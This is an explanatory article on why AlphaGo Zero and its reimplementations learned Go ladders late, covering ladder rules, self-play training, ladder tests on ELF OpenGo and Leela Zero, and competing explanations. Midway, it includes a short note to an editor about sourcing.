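# Why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in self-play

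## Ladders in Go and how AlphaGo Zero was trained

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A ladder (*shicho* in Japanese) captures stones by chasing them diagonally across the board, and beginners learn it early. The AI company DeepMind presented the Go program AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It started from the rules alone, trained on games against itself and became stronger than the earlier AlphaGo programs, yet DeepMind reported that it learned ladders only late in training.

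### Liberties, capture and atari

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines of the grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a connected group and share their liberties. Under the rules in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, diagonal neighbours are not connected, which is important in a ladder. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

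A group with one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Its owner can try to run by placing a stone on that liberty. *How to Play Go*, an introduction from the Nihon Ki-in (the Japanese Go association), shows that the new stone has to go directly next to the old one, since a diagonal move leaves the first stone just as easy to capture. Running helps only if the new stone adds enough liberties.

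### A ladder, move by move

Players name a point by its column letter and row number, counting from the lower left corner and skipping the letter I. In this example, a black stone at D4 has white stones on three sides, at D5, C4 and D3, and there is a fourth white stone at E3. The black stone has one liberty, E4, and it is Black's turn. In the diagram, X and the odd numbers are black stones, and O and the even numbers are white.

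```
    A B C D E F G H J
8   . . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . 8 . . .
6   . . . . 4 7 9 . .
5   . . . O 3 5 6 . .
4   . . O X 1 2 . . .
3   . . . O O . . . .
2   . . . . . . . . .
```

| Move | Black's liberties afterwards | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | E4 | 1 |
| 1. Black E4 | E5, F4 | 2 |
| 2. White F4 | E5 | 1 |
| 3. Black E5 | E6, F5 | 2 |
| 4. White E6 | F5 | 1 |
| 5. Black F5 | F6, G5 | 2 |
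| 6. White G5 | F6 | 1 |
| 7. Black F6 | F7, G6 | 2 |
| 8. White F7 | G6 | 1 |
| 9. Black G6 | G7, H6 | 2 |

Each move leaves Black with two liberties, and White must immediately take away the right one. If White had answered the first move at E5 instead of F4, Black would have run to F4 and had three liberties, too many for White to give atari again. *Day Eight*, a lesson in the introductory course of the online Go server Pandanet, teaches the chaser to block on the side the stones are running towards.

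Moves 5 to 8 repeat moves 1 to 4 one column to the right and one row up, and every four moves the pattern shifts by the same amount until the ladder meets another stone or the edge. On an otherwise empty board, it reaches the far corner. Black's move 57, at T18, touches the right-hand edge and gains one new liberty instead of two. White fills that liberty, T19, on move 58 and captures thirty stones. A player who sees this coming does not run, because every stone added to the chain will also be captured.

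### Ladder breakers

If there is one more black stone on the board before the chase starts, at J11, seven rows above the stone in trouble, the first 19 moves stay the same. On move 20 White plays J10, as the pattern requires, directly below J11. Black runs to K9, White blocks at L9, and Black runs to K10. This gives Black two liberties again, but the white stone at J10 now has black stones on three sides and is itself in atari.

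White cannot deal with both problems. If White gives atari at K11, Black captures the stone at J10 by playing H10, and the black group is out of atari. If White rescues J10 instead, Black has a free move to run. Blocking on the other side at move 20 does not help either, since Black then plays J10 and connects to J11. The ladder is broken, and the stone at J11 is the ladder breaker. (Pandanet's term is "ladder block".)

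White is then worse off than if the chase had never begun. The chasing stones stand on diagonals, so they are not connected, and Black can attack them in pairs. For example, a black stone at D6 puts D5 and E6 in atari at once. Starting a ladder that does not work is therefore a serious mistake, as is running from one that works.

A player can also play a breaker after the ladder has begun. In one of Pandanet's examples, White has a stone caught in a working ladder and plays a new stone in the opposite corner, which breaks the ladder and puts pressure on a black stone there. Black solves this by ignoring the threat and capturing the laddered stone at once. White then plays a second move in a row in the far corner and gets a favourable result there. A ladder in one corner can therefore affect the value of a move in another.

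### How people read ladders

Go players call working out a sequence of moves in their heads "reading". A ladder is long to read but has few branches, because the chaser must give atari every time and the other side usually has one sensible reply. *Combinatoric ladder* (lightvector, 2019) estimates that a simple computer search can settle most ladders, even those that cross the whole board, by examining a few hundred to a few thousand positions. It also describes a contrived exception in which the running side can choose, at six places, how far to go before turning. These choices multiply, so the search has to examine millions of positions. Such ladders are puzzles and seldom come up in play.

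For a person, the difficulty is more in keeping the imagined position clear. Hyperpape (2016) found that the imagined stones became fuzzy after eight or nine moves, and asked other players on a Go forum how they manage it, in *What's it like reading out a ladder?*. macelee, a 5-dan player (a strong amateur grade), suggested reading only the first few moves, enough to see the two diagonal lines along which the ladder will travel, and then looking along those lines for a stone. The ladder fails if an opposing stone lies between the lines or touches one of them from outside.

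The shortcut gives the right answer in the example above. White's chasing stones would form two lines, one through D5, E6 and F7 and the other through E3, F4 and G5. The first line continues to J10, and J11 touches it from outside. A player who knows the shortcut can see that the ladder is broken without reading the twenty or so moves before the collision. In the same discussion, Pio2001 similarly described following the "stairs" and imagining actual stones only near a complicated area. Another player passed on the rule that a ladder is six lines wide, counting the two running stones, a chasing stone on either side, and one more point beyond each chasing stone. J11 is on one of the two outermost lines.

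This rule of thumb can mislead. A forum member called schawipp posted two positions, each with a white stone between the diagonals and a black stone beside it, but with the pair one row higher in the second. The ladder works in one and fails in the other, and players have to read the last few moves before the collision to find out which. Pandanet's exercises include a similar case, in which a working ladder fails if a single white stone is moved over by one line. Ladders can also bounce off other stones and change direction, sometimes more than once.

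For this reason some players advise against the shortcut altogether. Toshiro Kageyama's textbook *Lessons in the Fundamentals of Go* recommends reading every move. In *Practicing reading ladders*, a thread started by philosophyandgo, one player suggested reading the ladder first and then using the diagonals to check the result, while another replied that following the diagonals would only weaken a learner's reading. Both players recommended Kageyama's exercise of moving the obstructing stones closer until the ladder is five or six steps long, reading that, and then moving the stones back a little at a time.

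Beginners are still taught ladders early. Pandanet introduces them on the eighth day of its course, along with a first explanation of reading. Way to Go's *45 Kyu Problems* introduces them even earlier. Kyu are the learners' grades, which count down as a player improves, and 45 kyu is about the lowest grade that makes sense. In the lesson, the learner chases one stone to the edge, then escapes from a second ladder with the help of a friendly stone. The lesson also quotes the proverb that nobody should play Go without knowing the ladder.

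A newcomer can learn the idea of the ladder from a teacher in one lesson, but people take much longer to learn to read long or cluttered ladders accurately. Go Magic's *Ladders* (2026), a course for players between 20 and 13 kyu, describes ladders as among the first things people learn and still a frequent source of mistakes. Pandanet tells its beginners that being able to read ladders would be proof of considerable improvement. The comparison with human beginners therefore applies only to the idea of the ladder.

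### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human teachers or proverbs. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games between human players, but the new program skipped this step and began with completely random play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

The program has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which estimates who will win. The tree search (in full, Monte Carlo tree search) explores future moves from the current position. Each pass, called a simulation, follows a line of moves into the tree and adds one new position at the end. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the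 moves that led there.

The policy and value together guide the search. The search first explores moves to which the policy gives a high probability, and it keeps exploring those that lead to good evaluations. It may visit a move with a very low probability only a few times or not at all, even if that move is the best on the board.

Training then runs in a loop:

1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first policies and values carry no knowledge of Go.
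2. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and it chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option.
3. For every position in these games, the program stores the search's visit counts and, once the game is over, the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its policy moves closer to the visit counts and its value closer to the actual result.
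5. The updated network guides the search in the next round of games.

The loop can improve play because the search usually finds better moves than the policy would pick on its own. Training the policy on the search's choices builds some of that improvement into the network, so the next search starts with a better policy. The winner of each game is the only outside information about whether the moves were good.

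Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is large when the network's outputs are far from their targets. For a single position it is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *v* is the network's value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and *z* is the game's actual result for the player to move, either −1 or +1. **p** is the policy, a list of move probabilities, and **π** is the list of probabilities that the search derived from its visit counts. The superscript T means that each entry of **π** multiplies the logarithm of the matching entry of **p**, and the products are added up. *θ* stands for the network's parameters, and *c* is a small constant.

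The first term of the loss penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gives a position a value of 0.4 and the player to move goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. The second term penalises a policy that differs from the search. If the search puts 75% of its weight on a move and the policy gives that move a probability of only 10%, the term is large and training raises the probability. The third term discourages very large parameters, which helps prevent the network from fitting chance features of particular games. No term refers to ladders or captures, so a ladder affects training only by changing which moves the search prefers or who wins the game.

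The input is equally bare, consisting of 17 planes, each a 19-by-19 grid of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last shows whose turn it is. The planes do not mark liberties, groups in atari or working ladders, although some other Go programs receive ladder information as input. In the worked example, AlphaGo Zero's network would receive the positions of D4, the white stones around it and J11. It would have to compute everything in the table of liberties itself.

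The network used in the three-day training run was 20 blocks deep, and nearly all of these were residual blocks containing two 3×3 convolutions each. A 3×3 convolution calculates new numbers for every point on the board from the numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, so it passes information one point further across the board. Information about the stone at J11 needs seven convolutions, or four blocks, to reach D4. The full network has enough convolutions to carry information from any corner to any other about twice over.

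According to Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo Zero trained by self-play for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I have not cited S1 or used its text. The researcher reported that the tool refused another copy of the same manuscript as "not to be used" and asked you to confirm this one, but I saw no answer. The loss function, input planes, 1,600 simulations and network details still need a source, because I took them from your brief, the researcher's note and general knowledge. If you clear S1, I can add the citation and the training figures.

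## What was observed, and what later programs reproduced

### The sentence in the 2017 paper

DeepMind reported its finding about ladders in a single sentence of *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). The paper calls it surprising that ladders were "only understood by AlphaGo Zero much later in training", since people learn them so early. "Much later" here means after the program had worked out for itself the concepts listed in the paper's preceding sentence, which include openings, tactics, capturing races, the endgame, and life and death (whether a group can escape capture for good).

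The paper is more exact about other parts of the game, giving the hour at which each of five standard corner sequences first appeared in self-play and plotting how often each occurred afterward. At hour 10 the program favoured a weak corner move. At hour 47 its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play, and it later preferred a new variation. The paper also includes three sample games. At hour 3 the program chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. At hour 19 it played with a basic grasp of life and death and of territory. At hour 70 it fought several battles at once in a game that White won by half a point. The whole run took about 72 hours and 4.9 million games, with 700,000 minibatches (sets of positions, each used for one update of the network).

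Silver and colleagues do not give the hour at which AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, and they include no test or graph of its ladder play. Their supplement contains full records of 20 games, one from each of 20 periods of the run, which a reader could search for ladders. But 20 games is a small sample, and a game in which no ladder comes up provides no evidence. Each side also had two hours to think, compared with about 0.4 seconds a move in training, so a long search could have made up for a network that misjudged ladders.

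David Silver, the paper's first author, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that early in training the program occasionally played ladders out across the whole board, even when it had "quite a sophisticated understanding of the rest of the game". One side is always making a serious mistake when this happens. He added that the fully trained program read all meaningful ladders correctly in the games DeepMind had analysed. Another participant pointed out that the paper does not specify how late the change came.

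Silver places the mistakes "early in training", while the paper places the understanding "much later". The two accounts are consistent if "late" means later than the program's other skills. It need not mean the last hours of the run, since hour 25 and hour 60 would both fit what DeepMind published.

"Understood" is just as vague, since it could mean that the network's policy picks the right move at once or that the tree search finds it after 1,600 simulations. Silver was talking about games, in which the network and the search work together, so his remark does not distinguish between the two. He also did not say how many games DeepMind had analysed or which ladders counted as meaningful.

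### The ELF OpenGo ladder test

Facebook's AI researchers made the measurement that DeepMind's paper lacks, using ELF OpenGo, their open reimplementation of AlphaZero. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero and learns in nearly the same way. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run with a 20-block network and 1,600 simulations a move, as in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but it lasted much longer, at 1.5 million minibatches and about 20 million self-play games.

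Two cuts to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, matter for the ladder results. The researchers reduced the rate to a tenth of its previous value after 500,000 minibatches and again after a million.

They built and ran the test as follows:

1. They had earlier put a prototype of the program on the Computer Go Server, a public site where Go programs play each other. From the games there they collected 100 that contained ladders.
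2. From each game they took the position that was decisive for the ladder.
3. They rotated and reflected each position to get eight versions of it. This makes 800 positions, but still only 100 different ladders.
4. They gave the positions to networks from successive stages of training and counted how often the program chose a mistaken move, once with 1,600 simulations and once with 6,400.

The error rate fluctuated considerably throughout the run. It generally fell while the learning rate was constant, rose after each cut, and then fell again. The program made fewer mistakes with the larger search, but it still made some at both settings, even late in training. Tian and colleagues conclude that the program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. They suspect that the network's design is the cause. They give the error rates only in a graph, on a scale that runs to 0.6.

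These error rates are probably higher than they would be for the ladders in an ordinary game. The researchers describe the test ladders as difficult, and a ladder that both players foresaw and avoided would probably not have entered the set. The positions also came from games played by the prototype, a close relative of the networks under test. If the prototype misplayed many of them, the test over-represents mistakes that its relatives share.

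Comparisons between stages are more reliable because every network was tested on the same positions. But a late network that plays much like the prototype could still do worse on this set than on a new one.

The program's overall strength also varied a great deal from one stage to the next, even after the learning rate came down. Some of the variation in the ladder results may therefore be noise from the training run.

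In the same run, the network's agreement with professional players' moves levelled off at about 46% after roughly 125,000 minibatches, less than a tenth of the way through training. The program was still making ladder mistakes at the end. The two measures are not directly comparable, since a network can match many professional moves in positions without ladders, but the order is consistent with DeepMind's statement that the program learned ladders late.

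### Strong play with weak ladders

ELF OpenGo became a superhuman player without solving the ladder problem. The prototype won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, using about 80,000 simulations a move. In some of these games, its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues take these drops as a sign of weaknesses that include ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at such moments but could not keep it.

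The prototype also beat Leela Zero, another open Go program, by 980 games to 18. In the forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, a player called Uberdude traced one of the 18 losses to a ladder the prototype misread.

*Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a set of slides by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues, shows three kinds of ladder mistake. The program sometimes ran a ladder and lost, sometimes ran a shorter one and lost, and sometimes failed to run one when it should have. According to the slides, the team had not solved ladders, and the program was strong because it tended to play other moves that avoid these situations.

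A program that can steer away from ladders may make few ladder mistakes in its own games even if it reads ladders badly. This weakens the evidence from Silver's remark about the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. A test with chosen positions is stronger evidence because the program cannot avoid the ladders in it.

The two teams' reports may also differ because Silver may have been describing a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, a 40-block network that DeepMind trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Facebook AI (2019) announced that its system never fully masters ladders "like AlphaZero", but DeepMind had reported only that AlphaGo Zero learned them late, and Silver had said that the fully trained program read ladders correctly.

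### Seven Leela Zero networks

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes Leela Zero as one of the most faithful reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers generated its self-play games on their own computers, and the project promoted new networks after matches against the current best one. Training ran from October 2017 to February 2021.

In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the amateur player xela tested seven of these networks, from successive stages of the project. xela set up two boards with the same ladder in the lower left corner. On one board the ladder works, and on the other a black stone in the far corner breaks it. In one version of each board, White has to decide whether to start the ladder. In the other, White has started it and Black has to decide whether to run. Each network had 2,000 simulations for each of the four positions.

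The table gives the results for White's decision. The policy figure is for starting the ladder, which is correct on the first board and a mistake on the second.

| Network | Blocks | Policy, working ladder | Policy, broken ladder | Choice, working ladder | Choice, broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | wrong | right |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | right | right |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | right | right |
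| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | right | wrong |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | right | wrong |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | right | wrong |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | right | right |

The policy's probability of starting the working ladder rises fairly steadily, from 28% to 97%. But the first six networks give almost the same probability to starting the broken ladder, so their policies had learned that chasing is usually good without learning to check whether the ladder works. Only network 258 gives clearly different probabilities for the two boards before searching.

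After about 1.5 million self-play games, Network 45 could challenge strong amateurs, but it misplayed the working ladder from both sides. As White it chose C3 instead, and as Black it tried to run. When it searched the ladder, it often gave atari from the wrong side. xela extended its search as White to a million simulations, and it still chose C3. It also chose C3 on the board where the ladder was broken, so its correct answer there doesn't show that it detected the breaker.

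Networks 57 and 91 got both boards right. On the working ladder, they rated the correct move highest from the first simulation, so they did not need a long search. They did need to search on the broken ladder, where network 57 took a little over 500 simulations to find a better move. Network 91 still evaluated a ladder in progress poorly. When its search had almost reached the end of the working ladder, one move before White's decisive atari, it put Black's chances at 69%. Once White had played the atari, it put White's chances at 100%.

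The next three networks were stronger players but did worse on the broken ladder. Their policies concentrated the search on fewer moves, leaving too few simulations for the critical line. Network 116, for example, gave Black's running move a probability of only 6%, so that move received 34 of the 2,000 simulations. The search followed the ladder partway, the network put White's chances at 79%, and the search stopped several moves short of the breaker. According to xela's summary, the same three networks also went wrong when playing Black on this board.

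The networks grew from 5 blocks to 40 during training, so it is hard to tell how much of the final improvement came from training itself. xela suggested that a bigger network might be all that was needed. Networks 45 and 57 both have five blocks, but only the later one handles the working ladder, so some of the early progress came without any growth. There is no same-size comparison for the step from network 173 to network 258, where the policy for the mistaken move falls from 82% to 3%.

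There are also very few positions, and they all involve the same ladder. Besides the breaker, the stones in the other three corners also change colour between the two boards. Uberdude, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that network 258 might have learned a simple association between a black stone in the top right corner and a failed ladder. One test would be to move the stone one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder, and see whether the policy changes at the right place. xela agreed this was a good idea, but the 28 tests did not include it.

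Another player in the thread, ez4u, found a position that caused trouble for a still later network, number 266. White has started the working ladder, and Black answers with a ladder breaker near the opposite corner, threatening to run with the stone in the ladder. Network 266 replied beside the new black stone with a move that did not make the ladder work again. Only three of its 1.3 million simulations included Black running. When ez4u put the running move on the board, the network's estimate of White's chances dropped within 2,000 simulations. KataGo, a different Go program, handled the same situation in 252 simulations.

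So network 266 could evaluate the danger once the position was on the board, but its policy kept the search from reaching that position. A single correct answer without search, like network 258's, does not show that a network can handle ladders in general.

### Was the learning sudden?

"Only understood much later" would be true whether AlphaGo Zero learned ladders suddenly or improved a little every hour and became reliable near the end. Telling which happened would require testing it on the same ladders repeatedly during training.

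In the closest comparable test, ELF OpenGo's ladder play improved, got worse after each cut in the learning rate and then recovered, rather than making a single late jump. Mistakes remained throughout. DeepMind also cut the learning rate in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, after 400,000 and 600,000 of its 700,000 minibatches, so that program's ladder play may have had similar setbacks, but DeepMind published nothing that would confirm this.

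The Leela Zero results look more abrupt, but seven snapshots cannot show what happened between them. Network 258 came 85 networks after network 173 and had twice as many blocks. The policy could have changed quickly or slowly at any point between the two. The program's choice of move can also switch suddenly when the underlying change is gradual. If the search slowly gives more simulations to the line that exposes a broken ladder, the program will keep choosing the wrong move until the evidence is strong enough for it to choose the right one.

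AlphaGo Zero's overall strength doesn't show when it learned ladders either. Silver and colleagues report that its progress in the three-day run was smooth. In the graph of the 40-day run that Silver and Hassabis published with the announcement, one reader noticed two fairly sharp rises, at roughly days 33 and 36, and wondered what the network had learned. Nobody has connected either rise to ladders. A program that avoids ladders could also learn to read them without becoming much stronger.

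Other replications add little about ladders. *Minigo*, a reproduction of AlphaZero on Google's cloud computers, could play evenly against Leela Zero after ten days of training on 800 specialised processors. The paper's abstract describes the program's strength and system but does not mention ladders.

Tian and colleagues released their ladder positions and the 20 million self-play games from the main run. Anyone could go through those games in order and count how often the program played out a losing ladder at each stage of training.

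## Three explanations and the evidence on each

Researchers and Go programmers have offered three explanations for why AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, and more than one could be right. The network's design may make ladders hard to learn, tree search may be too limited to read them, and self-play may teach little about ladders when neither player can read them.

### Network design

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and memorise specific situations instead. A network's design makes some kinds of pattern easier to learn than others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. A convolution applies the same small calculation at every point on the board, so a network that learns a shape in one corner can recognise it anywhere. This suits most tactics in Go, which depend on stones that are close together, but the outcome of a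 ladder can depend on one stone on the far side of the board.

AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network is deep enough to span the distance between a ladder and its breaker. Information can travel 1 + 2*n* points, diagonally or along the lines, through the opening convolution and *n* residual blocks. It therefore takes eight residual blocks (17 points) to reach a breaker 16 diagonal points away, since seven cover only 15 points. The network has 19 residual blocks after the opening convolution, so 11 remain to compute how the breaker affects the ladder's first move. For a breaker three points away, 18 remain.

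The final layer of the policy connects every point to every move, but it only adds up weighted signals. It can make a ladder move less likely whenever a black stone is in the far corner, but it cannot compute by itself whether that stone is on the path of a particular ladder.

Reach alone does not explain the mistakes. In the broken ladder that xela tested, the nearest breaker was 12 points from White's first move. That is well within the reach of Leela Zero's 10-, 15- and 20-block networks, yet their policies still favoured the chase.

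A network also needs a way to pass information along the diagonal. In a 2018 forum thread, *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a player called moha suggested that a network could learn to find the nearest stone on each of two neighbouring diagonals and compare their colours and distances. Convolutions can do this by relaying information one step per layer. In each layer, a point with a stone outputs the stone's colour, and an empty point copies what its diagonal neighbour held in the layer before. After ten layers, every point holds the colour of the nearest stone up to ten steps away in that direction. moha thought this was probably near the limit of what training could find, because several layers have to work together.

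The relay is also difficult to learn because a convolution shares its parameters across the board but not across layers. Training has to find the copying step separately for every layer, and a relay eight layers long does not help with a breaker nine points away. This fits a guess in Facebook AI Research's post about ELF OpenGo (2019) that each extra length of ladder requires extra training.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on network design. The researchers trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players. One had only convolutional residual blocks, while the other had seven of these and three Transformer blocks, in which information can pass directly between any two points on the board. They then froze both networks and trained a small extra output on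 each to predict whether a group caught in a ladder would escape. On 166,500 test ladders, the convolutional network was right 59.15% of the time and the mixed one 80.01%.

The dataset had equal numbers of escapes and captures, but the researchers counted predictions near the middle of the scale as wrong, so blind guessing could score below 50%. The gap between the networks is still large. They learned from the same games, and neither used search on the ladder test. Ten residual blocks can also carry information across the whole board, so the weaker network received information about the ladder breakers but used it poorly. However, the networks trained on human games, and Ju and colleagues measured the result at the end of training. The experiment shows that design affects how well a network learns ladders, but it does not show how much of AlphaGo Zero's delay was caused by design.

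Recognising a ladder on the board seems to be much easier. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, trained simple classifiers on the layers of ELF OpenGo's network to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. The classifiers worked best on the early layers, and the average score was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not have to predict whether a ladder worked.

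### How a finished network detects a breaker

In 2023, researchers looked inside Leela Zero's 40-block network to find out how it tells a working ladder from a broken one. They generated 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder, and added a breaker to one board in each pair. Without any tree search, the policy gave the move that continues the chase an average probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one. (These are geometric averages.)

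Each layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid of numbers. To find the channels responsible for the difference, the researchers used a method called activation patching:

1. They ran the network on the board with a breaker and saved its internal numbers.
2. They ran it again on the board without a breaker, but overwrote one channel with the saved numbers.
3. They measured how far the probability of the ladder move shifted toward its value on the board with the breaker.

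Overwriting an irrelevant channel changes nothing. Overwriting channel 118 in the first five residual blocks (layers 0 to 4) produced 79.9% of the difference on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the averages above, this corresponds to a fall from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the difference.

Channel 118 detects ladder breakers rather than ladders. When the researchers moved one of the chasing stones to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel looked nearly the same. The channel covers only one diagonal direction, and the other directions appear to have similar channels.

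This is evidence against pure memorising. A network that memorised particular ladders would have to store each combination of ladder and breaker separately. In this network, one channel has most of the effect on boards where both positions vary, and its signal appears almost as soon as the convolutions can deliver it.

The mechanism may be narrow, though. Information travels at most 11 points in the first five blocks, so the channel cannot have registered breakers more than 11 points away by layer 4. The researchers also used artificial boards and only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less well. They suspected that long ladders are scarce in the training games because players rarely play ladders out. Good results at familiar lengths and poor ones elsewhere are roughly what we would expect if Tian and colleagues' suspicion is right.

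A compact mechanism in a finished network does not explain why ladders took so long to learn, and the researchers did not follow the channel through training. If anything, the result makes the delay more puzzling, because a signal that fits into five blocks should be possible in a small network, at least for short ladders. The signal may still be hard to learn, since the researchers identified 154 combinations of channel and layer that help form it, and these accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

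### Tree search

Facebook AI Research also blames the search. Tree search is probabilistic, and even if each correct move in a ladder has a high probability, the whole sequence has a low one. Suppose the policy gives each correct move a probability of 95%. The probability of 30 correct moves in a row is then 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. For 60 moves, roughly the length of a ladder across the whole board, it falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05.

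This would be the right calculation for a program that drew each move at random from its policy. AlphaGo Zero's search instead follows the move with the highest score at each position:

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found after the move, *P* is the move's probability under the policy, *N* is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, *n* is the number of those that chose this move, and *c* is a constant. If the policy gives one move nearly all the probability, the search keeps choosing that move and reads one move further each time.

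If all moves have the same *Q*, the search divides its simulations approximately in proportion to the policy. Reading a line of *k* moves, each with probability *p*, then takes about (*p*⁻ᵏ − *p*) / (1 − *p*) simulations. The table applies this rough estimate to a 58-move ladder, the same length as the one in the worked example.

| Probability of each correct move | Probability of drawing all 58 at random | Simulations needed to read all 58 |
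|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.56 | 80 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 370 |
| 90% | 0.002 | 4,500 |
| 80% | 0.000002 | 2.1 million |

With 1,600 simulations, AlphaGo Zero could read the ladder to the end if its policy gave each ladder move a probability of 95%, but not 90%. Facebook therefore underestimates how far the search can read when the policy already strongly prefers the ladder moves. Its argument is stronger early in training, before the policy has learned to prefer them.

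The search needs to read only a few moves of a ladder if the network's value for the half-finished position is correct. A wrong value can make the search abandon the right line too soon, as happened in some of xela's tests.

In the thread started by MikeKyle, moha pointed out that a policy can be useful even if it treats every ladder as working, because the search then rejects the broken ones. This works for ladders near the current position, but a ladder that first appears deep in the search may get too few simulations. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the training method, which moves the policy toward the search's final choices and so should teach it to reject broken ladders too.

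A shortage of simulations can't be the only cause. ELF OpenGo made fewer ladder mistakes with four times as many simulations, so search matters, but the mistakes did not disappear. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested also did badly at a task without search.

The search may have slowed learning in another way, since its visit counts are also the policy's training targets. Tian and colleagues expected knowledge to spread backward through the game. At first, the search can find good moves only near the end, where the result is a few moves away. Once the network has learned those positions, it can guide the search a few moves earlier, and so on. In a ladder, the program would learn the final capture first and the opening atari last, since each stage depends on the one after it.

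The evidence for this backward spread across the whole game is weak. ELF OpenGo's opening moves lagged behind, but Tian and colleagues traced the lag to overfitting early in the run, and its middle-game and endgame moves improved at almost the same rate. Backward spread could still occur in ladders, because a ladder's first move depends on one long sequence.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network can also work out some future moves internally, before any tree search begins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained similarly to AlphaZero. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they looked inside the network for signs of the move the player would make after the opponent's reply.

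A simple classifier could identify that later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy. This information also affected the network's choice of first move. When the researchers overwrote the numbers for the square where the later move would land, the probability of the correct first move fell, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that often carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Reading a ladder would require a similar link between a distant breaker and the first atari.

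*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network processes several lines of play, though the results varied greatly with the position. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found a little look-ahead even in an image generator trained to draw its own next chess move. Researchers could read both the opponent's reply and the follow-up from the generator's internal numbers.

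A full-board ladder is much longer than seven moves. The chess network is also a Transformer, so information can travel between distant squares in one step. These studies make it plausible that a Go network can learn to follow a ladder internally, but they don't show that a convolutional one does.

Research on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, offers a closer parallel to the length problem. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network that plans a route by extending it one square at a time. On a large 40-by-40 level, the plan faded and the network could not extend it beyond 10 to 15 squares. A method that works over short distances can fail over long ones even if each step is simple.

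A network that looks ahead can also still choose a bad move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network. A Go network might likewise represent the correct outcome of a ladder and still choose the wrong move, so finding that outcome in its layers would not show that it plays ladders correctly.

### The training signal

Soon after DeepMind's paper appeared, Go programmers also suggested that self-play itself delayed the learning of ladders. Early in training neither player can read ladders, so the result of a ladder that decides the game is close to random, and understanding ladders matters less against an opponent who doesn't understand them either. Partial knowledge is also of little use. A program can learn life and death from small groups and go on to larger ones, but reading 20 moves of a ladder correctly helps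 little if there is a breaker at the 21st.

MikeKyle wondered whether programs would then use ladders to gamble, seeking them when behind and avoiding them when ahead. According to moha, early Leela Zero networks did sometimes favour ladders and sometimes not, probably depending on whether their training games contained more ladder wins or losses. This would make sense if the networks had learned only how often ladders succeed on average, but moha gave no measurements. A participant in another thread, *Leela Zero Stuck*, said that the nearly random games at the start of training contain no ladders.

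The problem with the coin-toss argument is that the result is unpredictable only to players who cannot read the ladder. The stones on the board already determine whether the ladder works, and if both sides play it out, the winner of the game is the right training target for the network. If the network gives every such position a value of 0, the value term of the loss is 1 each time, because the result is always +1 or −1. Reading the ladder correctly would cut that term to nearly 0.

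The overall benefit to training depends on how often such positions occur. If they made up one in 1,000 training positions (an invented figure), reading them all perfectly would reduce the average value term by only 0.001. Other skills could easily bring a larger improvement sooner. Ladders could also become rarer as the program gets stronger, if it learns to avoid them as ELF OpenGo did.

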